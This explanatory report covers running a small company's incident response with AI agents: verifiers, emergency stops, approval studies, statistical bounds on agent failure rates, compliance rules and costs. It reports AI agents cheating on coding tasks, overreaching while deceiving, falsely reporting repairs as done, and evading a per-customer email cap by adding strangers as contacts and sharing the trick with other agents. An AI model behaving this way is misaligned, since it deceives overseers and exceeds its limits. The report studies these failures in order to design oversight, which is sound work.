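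A separate verifier decides whether a repair worked. It should read the measurements itself, have no power to change anything, and ignore the repair agent's summary. Ordinary software can check whether test purchases succeed and whether anyone has altered an alert. A second model can read the agent's log for less obvious tricks, but a person still needs to review ambiguous cases. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found that a model was highly effective at spotting clear cases of cheating on programming tasks, and that adding hidden tests helped very little.

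These checks work only if the agent can't alter its own log. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 25 cases that involved both overreach and deception. No agent in the collection effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. That is encouraging for a small company, but a collection of known incidents leaves out any that an agent successfully hid.

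If the agent fails, a scripted runbook like the one that did well in SRE-Marathon can take over. The ticket company should keep its scripts and their credentials outside its main cloud, where the agent can't reach them. The outside monitor could then work through a fixed sequence:

1. After two failed test purchases, it alerts the agent.
2. If purchases still fail ten minutes later, it withdraws the agent's permission to make changes, so that the agent and the script don't interfere with each other.
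3. It runs the script, which undoes the latest release if that is safe and restarts checkout.
4. If purchases still fail five minutes after that, it shows customers a page saying that sales have paused and phones the founder.

By the time her phone rings, about 17 of the 43 minutes in the monthly error budget have gone.

### Who presses the stop button?

Google's emergency control, the "Red Button", lets its engineers pause every agent action in progress, block new ones, or withdraw permission to act without approval from all agents at once. The ticket company could build a simpler version by making its policy gate refuse every request from the agent. Disabling the agent's login may not be enough, because temporary credentials can remain valid until they expire. The founder should be able to turn on this block from her phone, without going through the agent or the model provider.

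Software can also stop an agent, as the monitor does in step 2. This works when the signal is clear, such as purchases failing, but less well when an agent is slowly corrupting ticket prices while purchases go through. Stopping an agent halfway through a repair can leave traffic split between two versions or a database change half finished, and someone then has to decide whether to complete or reverse the change.

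An alarm doesn't help if nobody is on call to answer it. If the ticket company's 24 incidents a year were as hard as those in Incident-Arena, even the best agent there would leave about nine for the script or the founder. She would get fewer calls than she does now, but they could come on any night, so someone would have to be reachable every night. Otherwise, some outages would last until morning, and a single six-hour outage would use more than eight months of the company's error budget.

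## Which decisions and duties still need a person?

If somebody has to be reachable every night, the company must also decide what is worth waking them for. An agent could request approval before every change, or only before risky ones. It could act alone and call a person when something goes wrong, or follow rules a person wrote in advance and leave a record for that person to check later.

### Four ways to divide the decisions

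Requiring a person to approve every change puts each decision in front of someone who may know things the telemetry doesn't show. On the Friday of the ticket sale, the agent couldn't tell whether the developer had meant to cut the connection pool to five, but the developer could have answered in seconds. This arrangement is also more practical for a small company than a large one. Two incidents a month with three proposed changes each would produce six requests a month. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes developers who make dozens or hundreds of such decisions a day. The drawback is that customers keep seeing errors until somebody answers.

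Approving only risky changes leaves that person more attention for the decisions that matter. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) divides actions into denied, allowed and human-approved, much like the ticket company's sample policy. The paper's division depends on whether anyone can undo the action and how much harm a mistake would do. Some engineers already work this way by habit. Kai, for example, told Anthropic for *Running auto mode in production* that he lets an agent write all his code without asking for approval, but goes back to approving its steps when the work affects other teams.

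This approach fails if the sorting is wrong. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested a language model that sorted tools into categories such as spending and deleting, using only their names, descriptions and input formats. When a simulated rule banned a category, 14% of the tools in it were still allowed. Sending uncertain cases to a person reduced that to 11%. A startup with five permitted actions can sort them by hand, which is safer.

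Under supervision by exception, the agent acts first and a person steps in only when called. This is fast because the agent can begin a repair before a person could respond. But somebody or something has to recognise when a person is needed. Agents often miss their own failures, so an outside check, such as the ticket company's test purchases, must also be able to call the person.

The fourth approach, setting policy and auditing afterwards, lets people make decisions during working hours, when they have time to think and colleagues to consult. It also scales best. Papapanagiotou and colleagues argue that, as AI multiplies the volume of code, reading it line by line would tire reviewers and lead to rubber-stamping. They want engineers to review designs, intentions and policies instead. A weekly audit can also reveal patterns that no single request would, such as an agent that restarts checkout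 every Thursday. An audit can't undo an email that 5,000 people have already read, so this approach suits actions the company can reverse.

The ticket company could use all four: audit restarts weekly, let the agent roll back simple releases unless a test purchase fails, approve changes to the live database one by one, and bar the agent from deleting anything. Some decisions don't fit any rule. If payments start failing during a big sale, the company can keep selling and risk charging people twice, or pause and anger the band. An agent can estimate the harm from each option, but the founder has to answer to the band for the choice.

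### What people do with approval requests

Of the four approaches, all but pure auditing depend at some point on a person reading a request and refusing a bad one. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do a coding task with an agent and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

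Anthropic's automated check, a model that reviews each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%. In this experiment, adding human approval would have raised that only to 89.6%, because the testers caught just six commands that the check missed.

Anthropic was promoting that check, and the testers worked in an artificial environment where they had nothing of their own to lose. A founder would probably take more care with her own database. The company also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check, but users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes production changes themselves.

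Developers describe similar habits. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 47.7% believed they read them carefully, 20.6% approved by default, and 33.6% had grown less careful over time. People tend to overrate their own diligence, so the true figures may be worse. But 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges.

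A careful reviewer can still approve a harmful command if the request doesn't show what the command will do. For example, approving `python3 setup.py` permits whatever code that file contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents' handling of files and finds that user review was a factor in 105. Users had turned on automatic approval in 80 of those cases, and the prompt was uninformative in 31, with some cases involving both.

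The requests in Yan's experiment were plainer, describing each action in everyday words. In it, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve or block every action blocked 59.6% of those seven, far more than Anthropic's testers caught. The plain wording may have helped, though Yan's participants also saw far fewer requests.

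Another group first wrote standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. They blocked only 39.6% of the overreach. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Yan doesn't know why they were so lenient, and recruited some of this group later without random assignment. Still, the result suggests that each entry in the "needs approval" column of the ticket company's policy should include grounds for refusal. For example, "ask before adding a sixth server" is weaker than "approve a sixth server only if a sale is on and test purchases are failing".

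People do reject proposals when they have something substantial to judge. Users of Anthropic's coding agent reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans it presents. Some of the difference must arise because most commands are routine, but it is still some reason to ask the founder to approve one repair plan, with its purpose and risks, instead of eight separate commands.

### Too little context at three in the morning

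None of these studies tested people who had just been woken. The founder would have to judge a repair soon after waking, without having watched the problem develop. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes the same difficulty in factories and power plants. Operators who ran a process by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing, but anyone who has to take over quickly from an automatic system must decide with minimal information.

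The ticket company can't spare half an hour for catching up, because that would use 69% of its monthly error budget. So the founder will tend to approve whatever the agent suggests, and her approval adds little unless the request includes possible reasons to refuse.

A useful request might read: "Restart checkout. About 250 waiting requests will fail. Test purchases have failed since 18:01. This won't fix the cause." It should also label the live database as live, based on the cloud provider's records, and include how to undo the change and what will happen if she doesn't answer. Salerno and colleagues also recommend letting users specify whether they are rejecting one action or the whole approach. Otherwise, an agent that is refused permission for one deletion may try another way to delete the same data.

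### Bainbridge's ironies and Google's answer

Bainbridge argued more broadly that automation can make the human part of a job harder. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave people the rest, which tends to be the unusual and difficult cases. People also get less practice, so they recall what they know less easily and have fewer chances to learn by acting and seeing the results. An operator who takes over during a fault may therefore be less skilled than before automation, even though the task requires above-average skill.

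Watching the system isn't a substitute for running it. Even highly motivated people can't pay effective attention to a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Even requiring them to keep a log may not help, because they can write down the numbers without noticing what they are. A founder who audits the agent's record every Monday could fall into the same habit.

Automation can also hide a developing failure by compensating for it, as a second checkout server would have hidden the connection-pool fault.

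Developers get less practice with incidents as the agent improves. If the best agent in Incident-Arena left nine of the ticket company's 24 yearly incidents unrepaired, each of the three coders would handle about three a year. An agent that repaired 95% would leave one or two a year among them, and each coder would face a real incident about once every two and a half years. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training people. She also worried that existing systems relied on the skills of former manual operators, which their successors would not have. At a startup, the first developer hired after the agent took over would be in the successor's position.

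Papapanagiotou and colleagues disagree, calling it counterproductive to preserve manual skills artificially when the work no longer scales. They say engineers should become "architects of AI safety" who write the limits, collect examples of good repairs and govern what the agents do.

This argument is persuasive for routine skills, since nobody needs to practise restarting a server by hand if a reliable script does it. But Google's own design still sends an incident to a person when AI Operator can't find the cause, so someone must be able to investigate it. Writing good limits also takes operational knowledge. For example, the rule caps the connection pool at 50 because somebody learned what happens when one program takes too many connections.

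Google's method for testing agents depends on people continuing to do repairs. After an engineer ends an incident, software suggests a description of what they did, and the engineer accepts, corrects or rejects it. Google then tests agents against these records. If agents did all the repairs, the supply of human examples would shrink, and tests would increasingly compare agents with one another.

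Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where stopping is simple and cheap. The ticket company can stop more easily than a power plant or an aircraft because it can pause sales. To prepare for other problems, the company could adapt her suggestion that operators take manual control for a short time in each shift. Once a month, a coder could diagnose a minor fault before reading the agent's analysis, and once a quarter, another could restore a backup without the agent's help. Bainbridge also advised teaching general strategies instead of fixed responses, because unknown faults can't be simulated.

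### How an agent could earn more freedom

At Google, people approve an agent's repairs at first. The agent can act alone only in specific situations where it has shown sustained, statistically significant success on examples that human experts have checked. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe approval partly as a short stage to build trust. A small company can follow the same principle but will struggle to collect the evidence of success it requires.

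Let *p* be the chance that the agent seriously mishandles an incident. If incidents are independent, the chance of *n* in a row without a serious failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

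| Clean incidents | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Time at five incidents a month |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 4 months |
| 60 | 4.9% | 1 year |
| 300 | 1.0% | 5 years |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 50 years |

A startup with five incidents a month needs about 50 years without a serious failure to show that its failure rate is below one in 1,000. The ticket company, with two incidents a month, needs 125 years. A single failure raises the requirement from about 3,000 incidents to about 4,740, which takes 79 years at five a month.

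Even those figures hold only if the agent and the service stay the same. A new model has different strengths and faults, so the old model's record only partly applies to it. The count is also accurate only if the company notices every failure. If the agent falsely reports a repair and nobody checks, the company will count the incident as a success.

A record of approvals is weak evidence for the same reason, since a founder may have approved 60 repairs without checking them. It is better to hide the agent's proposal until a person has chosen a repair, then compare the two and check which would have worked.

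The acceptable failure rate depends on how much harm a failure would do, so one in 1,000 isn't the right standard for every action. After a year of 60 clean restarts, the true failure rate could still be 4.9%, or about three bad restarts a year. If each delays customers by two minutes, the ticket company might accept that. But for an action that could destroy every order, even one in 1,000 may be too high, so it makes sense to keep that action blocked however good the agent's record is.

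Deciding separately for each kind of repair whether the AI may act without approval leaves less evidence for each decision. If 60 incidents a year divide equally among five kinds of repair, each kind has only 12 trials. Even if all 12 succeed, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate for that kind of repair is 22%.

### Substitutes for fifty years of incidents

A vendor can collect evidence much faster than a single startup can. A thousand customers with five incidents each a month would produce 3,000 incidents in about 18 days. But the average failure rate can be low even if the agent works badly for some customers. Suppose it seriously fails in 1% of incidents at a tenth of the companies and never at the others. The average is one in 1,000, but a startup in that tenth faces ten times that risk. The vendor also decides what counts as a failure and may never hear about some failures.

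A startup should ask which part of the product a vendor's track record covers. In their survey, Zhao and colleagues treat evidence as support only for the component that was tested. If a vendor's agent has diagnosed 3,000 real incidents, that record doesn't show that the agent can safely carry out repairs.

Simulation is cheap, but it can test an agent only on faults its designers thought of. At the prices in Incident-Arena, 3,000 attempts with Claude Opus 5.5 would cost about $6,000. That benchmark has only 20 tasks, though, and repeating a task doesn't show how the agent handles a different one. An agent could handle every simulated fault and still fail the first time a real disk behaves in a way the designers didn't anticipate.

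Replaying past incidents gives a more realistic mix of faults, but the recording often gives the agent the benefit of hindsight because it contains measurements that responders collected after they knew where to look. The recording also can't react to what the agent does. If the agent restarts a service that the original engineer left alone, nobody knows what would have happened next. Zhao and colleagues point out that operational actions change both the system and the evidence available for the next decision.

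These methods are better at ruling out bad agents than at proving good ones safe. An agent that fails three of the ticket company's ten saved incidents isn't ready, but one that passes all ten could still fail a quarter of the time. The company can let an agent that passes take one kind of reversible action without approval, with a low limit on the damage it can do, and require approval again after any serious failure.

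### What regulators, card companies and auditors require

Some duties apply no matter how well the agent works. Two EU laws and two industry standards are the most likely to affect a startup's staffing.

| Rule | Startups it covers | Does it require human action? |
|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Those that handle personal data and are based in the EU or serve people there | It makes the company responsible and requires a contact point |
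| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software or hardware products sold in the EU | It makes the manufacturer responsible |
| SOC 2 | Those whose business customers ask for an audit report | It depends on the controls the company adopts |
| PCI DSS | Those that handle payment card data or can affect its security | Yes, named people must be available at all hours |

**The GDPR** (Regulation (EU) 2016/679) requires a company that controls personal data to report a breach to the supervisory authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible. Article 33 exempts breaches that are unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk, but has no exemption for small companies. A startup that processes data for other businesses, as PocketOS does for car rental firms, must instead tell those businesses "without undue delay".

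The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates national regulators, counts accidental destruction or loss of personal data as a breach, so an agent that deletes the customer table can cause one without an attacker being involved. Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023), a power cut that delays a media company's newsletter is unlikely to need reporting, whereas a hospital that can't reach critical patient records could put lives at risk. If the ticket company permanently lost its orders, someone would have to assess how the loss affected the buyers.

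The 72 hours start once the company is reasonably certain that a breach has occurred, after a short investigation if it needs one. The guidelines don't address a breach that only an AI agent has noticed. But the EDPB expects companies to have measures that detect breaches promptly, and warns that failing to act in time could count as a failure to notify. A company that notified late because nobody had read the agent's report would therefore have a weak excuse.

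The notice must describe the breach, its likely consequences and the company's response, and give a contact for more information. The company can send the details in stages. An agent could draft all of this, and Article 33 does not require a human to send it, but the EDPB advises directing reports of security events to "a responsible person or persons". A contractor may file the notice, but the company remains legally responsible and risks a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover.

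The EU may loosen these rules. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on October 21 that member states had agreed on a position on simplifying data protection and incident reporting. According to DiarioSabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026), the Council wants longer deadlines and a review of which breaches companies must report. The proposal must first go through the negotiations White describes in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, so the 72-hour deadline still applies.

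**The Cyber Resilience Act** has a shorter deadline. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to report both security flaws in their products that attackers are exploiting and severe incidents that affect a product's security. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, they have 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a full notification. They must also send a final report within 14 days of a fix for a flaw, or within a month for an incident.

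The Act covers many software products and the remote data processing they rely on, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. It generally doesn't cover ordinary websites. If the ticket company also offered a phone app in the EU, the Act would probably cover the app and the servers behind it. The duty applies to products already on the market, even ones the maker no longer supports, but according to Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, companies don't have to search their old products for flaws.

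The Act doesn't say who at the company must file the warning. Because the 24-hour limit can start on a Saturday, in practice the company needs either a person it can reach or an agent it trusts to report to the authorities on its own. A false report would be hard to take back. Micro and small enterprises must still report, but the Act exempts them from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline.

**SOC 2** is an independent accountant's report on a company's controls. It isn't a law, but business customers often ask for the report before they buy software. Under its criterion for change control, CC8.1, a company should authorise, test and approve changes to its systems, but the criterion doesn't specify that a human must approve each one. The company describes its own controls, and in the fuller type of report, the auditor checks whether it followed them over a period of months. If a startup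 states that a second developer approves every release and then lets an agent merge its own code, the auditor will record an exception. The startup should describe the rules it actually uses, including which changes the agent may release, and keep evidence that it follows them.

**PCI DSS**, the payment card industry's security standard, comes closest to requiring operations staff. Version 4.0.1 requires a company to designate specific personnel to be available around the clock to respond to suspected or confirmed security incidents. Personnel can include contractors and consultants, so a startup can pay an outside firm to provide the cover, but an AI agent doesn't qualify. The standard also requires authorised parties to approve changes to production systems.

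The way a startup takes payments determines how much of this it has to demonstrate. If the ticket company sends buyers to a payment company's page and never handles card numbers, it can usually complete the shortest self-assessment, which requires an incident response plan but not round-the-clock staff. If it builds its own card form and passes the numbers through its own servers, it needs someone on call for security incidents, however reliable its agent is.

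## How do small companies run their services now, and at what cost?

Founders who use AI agents and have no operations staff mostly still respond to alerts themselves. Their accounts show what is possible, but failed companies rarely publish theirs, and some of these founders sell AI products.

### Founders who answer their own alarms

Maor Shlomo had no employees when he built Base44, which turns a customer's description into working software. He launched it in February 2025 and had sold it to Wix for $80 million by June. Nolan (2026) reports in *Solo founders are using AI to do the work of entire teams* that Shlomo's AI agents sorted customer feedback, looked for design problems, and built and ran tests. Nobody else watched the servers at night, so Shlomo set an alarm every two to three hours to check them himself. One night a traffic spike took the platform down, and he caught it within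 ten minutes instead of six hours. That was partly luck, because with checks that far apart an outage would go unnoticed for 60 to 90 minutes on average. An ordinary uptime monitor that phoned him would have alerted him faster and woken him only when there was an outage.

Ben Cera has no employees at Polsia, which charges $49 a month for agents that build and run a customer's online business. In a February 2026 Mixergy interview, *This AI generates $689K*, he describes waking up to a database fault caused by growing traffic. A program that checks his infrastructure every 30 minutes had raised a warning. Two AI models researched the fault for a few minutes and proposed a fix. Cera asked one of them to double-check it, then released it himself, which is L1 on Google's scale.

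Cera compared this with employing several strong engineers in different time zones. The comparison overstates the saving, because he never had such a team. He was also considering letting the models release emergency fixes without telling him. By May, he was saying in Mixergy's *Polsia* that support tickets already led to automatic fixes in production. *How a Solo Founder Cloned Himself With AI*, by henrythe9th, reports that separate agents sort the bugs, write the fixes, test them and release them. GTMnow's *Inside the Company that Raised $30M at a $250M Valuation* reports that customers can still text Cera directly when something breaks.

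Indie Hackers' *Growing a fully-autonomus business to a $500k/mo in 3 months* describes a broken email route at Polsia that left 20 payment disputes unanswered and almost got the company's Stripe account flagged. These failures would not have shown up as a server outage, but a daily test message to the support address could have revealed the broken route. Cera says that if he started again, he would invest more in monitoring from the first day.

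The second failure involved a limit of two unsolicited emails a day for each customer's business. When a customer asked how to get around it, an agent noticed that the limit didn't apply to known contacts, so it added strangers to the contact list and emailed them as if they had written first. The agent also saved the method in a library that other customers' agents could use. Cera eventually deleted all the agents' stored memory. A cap on all outgoing messages, enforced outside the agents, would have been harder to avoid.

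"Zero employees" also leaves out many of the people involved. Polsia rents its web servers from Render and its database from Neon, whose engineers keep those services running. Four other startups supply agent infrastructure, isolated environments, a browser, and email. Cera calls these partners his "proxy" for employees. He also uses outside lawyers.

Pieter Levels gives his agent more freedom. Demand Curve credits him with more than 40 products, over $3 million a year and no employees. In *I ran Claude Code on the server in bypass mode*, he describes letting the agent change his live servers with permission prompts turned off. He tests most changes by reloading the site. He reports in *I've been coding almost solely on my VPS with Claude Code* that over about a year, the agent made two mistakes that stopped a site from loading for about 10 seconds.

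That is a much better record than the benchmarks suggest, but Levels was doing easier work. He mostly asks for changes to programs he knows and checks the result straight away, whereas an agent on call has to find an unknown fault while everyone is asleep. Reloading a page won't reveal every problem with stored data. On Hoodmaps, his map of city neighbourhoods, visitors had been unable to add labels for several years because of database trouble. Levels could tolerate this, but a ticket shop that couldn't record orders would have to close.

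A year without losing a database is also too short to rule out rare disasters. Levels keeps several backups on and off site, and he would add a staging server if he worked at a big company. In a post on Indie Hackers, the maker of IndieQuery, who runs a coding agent on a €5-a-month server, recommends working directly in production only for non-critical apps.

Agents can make being on call less disruptive. The developer behind domenic.me can use his phone on a train to have models fix production bugs, but he still has to notice the message and decide what to do.

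Some founders couldn't take over from the agent if it failed. Dana Snyder, whom Nolan also interviewed, has no technical background and built a platform for nonprofits with Replit's tools. SaaStr kept using Replit after losing its database, and someone there admitted in a later post to not knowing how two of its apps work internally. SaaStr now has Claude check the work of Replit's agent, because an agent working alone tends to report unfinished work as done. If both models misunderstood a fault, SaaStr would need an outside developer who had never seen the code.

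### Agents that hosts and vendors operate

A startup can also leave part of the work to an agent that its hosting company runs. Cloudways, DigitalOcean's managed hosting service, has more than 90,000 servers and half a million applications. DigitalOcean explained in March 2026 how its agent investigates them:

1. Monitoring software detects a problem on a customer's server and alerts the agent.
2. The agent requests a command, which goes into a queue.
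3. Ordinary automation software runs the command through a special account that can use only certain commands and files.
4. The agent reads the result and continues until it has enough information.
5. The customer receives a diagnosis, instructions for a repair and possible fixes.

People check a random sample of the agent's reports, and a second model reviews the reports' quality. DigitalOcean says the reports are much faster and more consistent than those from human support staff, but gives no figures and no success rate for repairs. It sells both the hosting and the AI platform behind the agent, so it has an interest in a favourable account.

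DigitalOcean says Cloudways' workload requires hundreds of human support agents. Even 500 would be only one for every thousand applications, so a host can offer a small customer some expert help for a modest fee. The AI agent is best at problems that many websites share, such as full disks, unwanted bots and faulty configuration rules. It would be much less suited to a fault in the ticket company's own payment code.

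In a DigitalOcean press release from August 2025, the owner of Mint Media, which manages more than 180 websites, says the agent saved his team 15 hours in one month. About half of that came from a single problem that would have taken seven or eight hours. This is a customer's estimate in a seller's announcement, and the agent might save much less in an ordinary month.

Komodor sells an agent for companies that run their own systems on Kubernetes. Its co-founder, Itiel Shwartz, says in TechTarget's *AI agents' role in IT infrastructure is expanding* that the agent solves "something like 30%" of cases on its own and tells a person only afterwards. This figure also comes from a seller, and "case" is not defined. If it held for the ticket company's 24 incidents a year, the agent would handle about seven and leave 17. At the success rate of the best model in Incident-Arena, nine would be left,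 but that rate was measured on a different mix of problems.

Vendors tend to give the agents they use internally more freedom than the ones they set up for new customers. Traversal, another seller, told WorkOS that its internal agent diagnoses a fault and prepares the fix without asking, but needs a human to review it. For a new customer, Traversal may disable every tool that changes anything. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes an agent that responds first when the company's software builds fail. The agent took hours to set up, and the starter kit Anthropic offers to others is read-only.

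### What continuous cover costs

A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty around the clock takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before holidays and sick leave. At $150,000 a year each, including taxes and benefits, they would cost $52,500 a month. The eight engineers Google recommends for on-call cover from one site would cost $100,000 a month, though they would spend most of their time on other work.

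The ticket company can't afford either team, so using an agent wouldn't save it the cost of one. Its realistic alternative to an agent is one operations hire at $12,500 a month. That person would work 24% of the hours in a week, and the coders would still share night coverage.

In SRE-Marathon, Tian and colleagues paid between $0.09 and $4.45 in model fees for each 90-minute agent run. At those rates, running an agent continuously for 30 days would cost roughly $43 to $2,136. The most expensive agent scored lower than the cheapest (8.1 compared with 28.0), and each repaired about 1% of the faults. Keep-agent, the top scorer, would cost about $346 a month.

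A service with few incidents needs far fewer model calls than that benchmark used. Twenty investigations a month would cost about $66 at $3.28 each, the average for GPT-6 Astra in Incident-Arena. Much larger bills usually include other work. Nolan reports that lean startups can spend hundreds of thousands of dollars a month on AI. Cera told Mixergy that Polsia's model bill had reached $1.5 million in one month, mainly for writing customers' code. That exceeds the company's average monthly revenue, which is about $833,000 based on the $10 million a year he stated.

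For the ticket company, the larger costs are people's time and the services around the agent. The budget below rests on these assumptions, which a founder should replace with real figures:

- The company has 24 incidents a year, a third of them at night.
- An incident takes six hours of a coder's time, Google's average, or one hour of review if the agent repairs it.
- A coder's time costs $100 an hour, and a broken night costs half of the next working day.
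- Maintaining the agent's rules and tests takes four hours a month.
- An outage lasts an hour if a person repairs it and 15 minutes if the agent does.
- An ordinary hour of outage affects 40 orders at $3 commission each. Half the buyers return later, so the company loses $60.

| Monthly cost | No agent | Agent repairs 15 of 24 | Agent repairs 7 of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra for managed hosting and spare copies | $300 | $300 | $300 |
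| Separate backups and outside monitoring | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| Model fees | $0 | $66 | $66 |
| Maintaining the agent's rules and tests | $0 | $400 | $400 |
| Time spent on incidents | $1,200 | $575 | $908 |
| Broken nights | $267 | $100 | $189 |
| Lost commission | $120 | $64 | $94 |
| **Total** | **$1,987** | **$1,605** | **$2,057** |

An agent as good as the best in Incident-Arena would save the company $382 a month. One that matched Komodor's 30% would cost it $70 more than having no agent. On these assumptions, the agent has to repair at least nine incidents a year to pay for itself.

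Doubling the price of the model would add only $66, but doubling the maintenance time would add $400 and eliminate the saving even for the better agent. The table also leaves out the cost of incidents that the agent makes worse, so it probably overstates the saving.

Paying an outside firm $1,500 a month to handle the night incidents that the agent can't repair would raise the total with the better agent to $3,105. The firm would also need access to the ticket company's systems and time to learn them, or it could do little more than follow the runbook.

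### Three startups with different losses

Whether that extra cover is worth buying depends on what an outage or a lost database would cost. The figures for the three example startups below are invented but plausible.

**The internal tool** tracks office equipment for one client. Fifty people use it during working hours. For each hour it is down, each person loses six minutes of work. At $60 an hour per person, an outage costs $300 an hour. If the database were lost, re-entering the records would take 80 hours and cost $4,800.

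**The online shop** is the ticket company. A big sale brings 6,000 orders an hour. The company earns $3 commission on each, so if half the buyers return later, an hour's outage costs $9,000. Suppose the database disappears with no usable backup while 20,000 tickets are outstanding. The company can rebuild 90% of the orders from payment records and emails. It refunds the other 2,000 at $50 each and spends 300 hours on the work at $100 an hour, for a total of $130,000.

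The health-data service stores blood pressure readings for 5,000 patients at 30 clinics. For every hour of an outage, each clinic loses one hour of staff time, worth $40. Losing the database would cost $400,000 for new measurements ($80 a patient), $100,000 for legal help and notices, and $360,000 in a year's fees if every clinic left.

| | Internal tool | Online shop | Health-data service |
|---|---|---|---|
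| One hour of outage, ordinary working day | $300 | $60 | $1,200 |
| One hour of outage, worst time | $300 | $9,000 | $1,200, plus possible harm to a patient |
| Lost database | $4,800 | $130,000 | $860,000, and past readings are gone |

The internal tool can stay down all weekend at no cost, so nobody needs to be on call for it. A weekday outage from nine to five would cost $2,400, so quick repair during office hours is worth more than night cover.

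For the online shop, the timing of an outage matters more than its length. If the better agent leaves three night incidents a year unresolved and each lasts six hours, the shop loses at most $1,080 in commission, far less than the $18,000 a year for an outside firm. The 99.9% target is therefore stricter than the shop needs on an ordinary night. But one bad hour during a big sale costs as much as 150 ordinary hours, so a coder should be at a computer whenever a popular band's tickets go on sale.

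Money is a poor measure of harm at the health-data service. The $1,200 covers only the staff's wasted time, but a doctor who can't see a dangerous reading may give the wrong treatment. An agent that wrongly reports a successful repair could also do more harm there than one that stops and calls a person, because clinics might trust incomplete records.

The cost of a lost database also affects how much access an agent should have. Suppose the better agent saves each startup about $4,600 a year, as it would the ticket company, but adds some risk of destroying the only copy of the data. The expected loss cancels the saving once the added risk reaches about 95% a year for the internal tool, 3.5% for the shop and 0.5% for the health-data service. Nobody has measured this risk for agents in ordinary use, so neither the shop nor the health-data service can assume that its risk is below its threshold.

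An average also understates the danger to a small company. At 3.5% a year, the shop would lose its database about once in 28 years, but with $100,000 in the bank, it might not survive the first loss. Backups in a separate account, at an assumed $50 a month, would pay for themselves if they prevented one such loss in 216 years.
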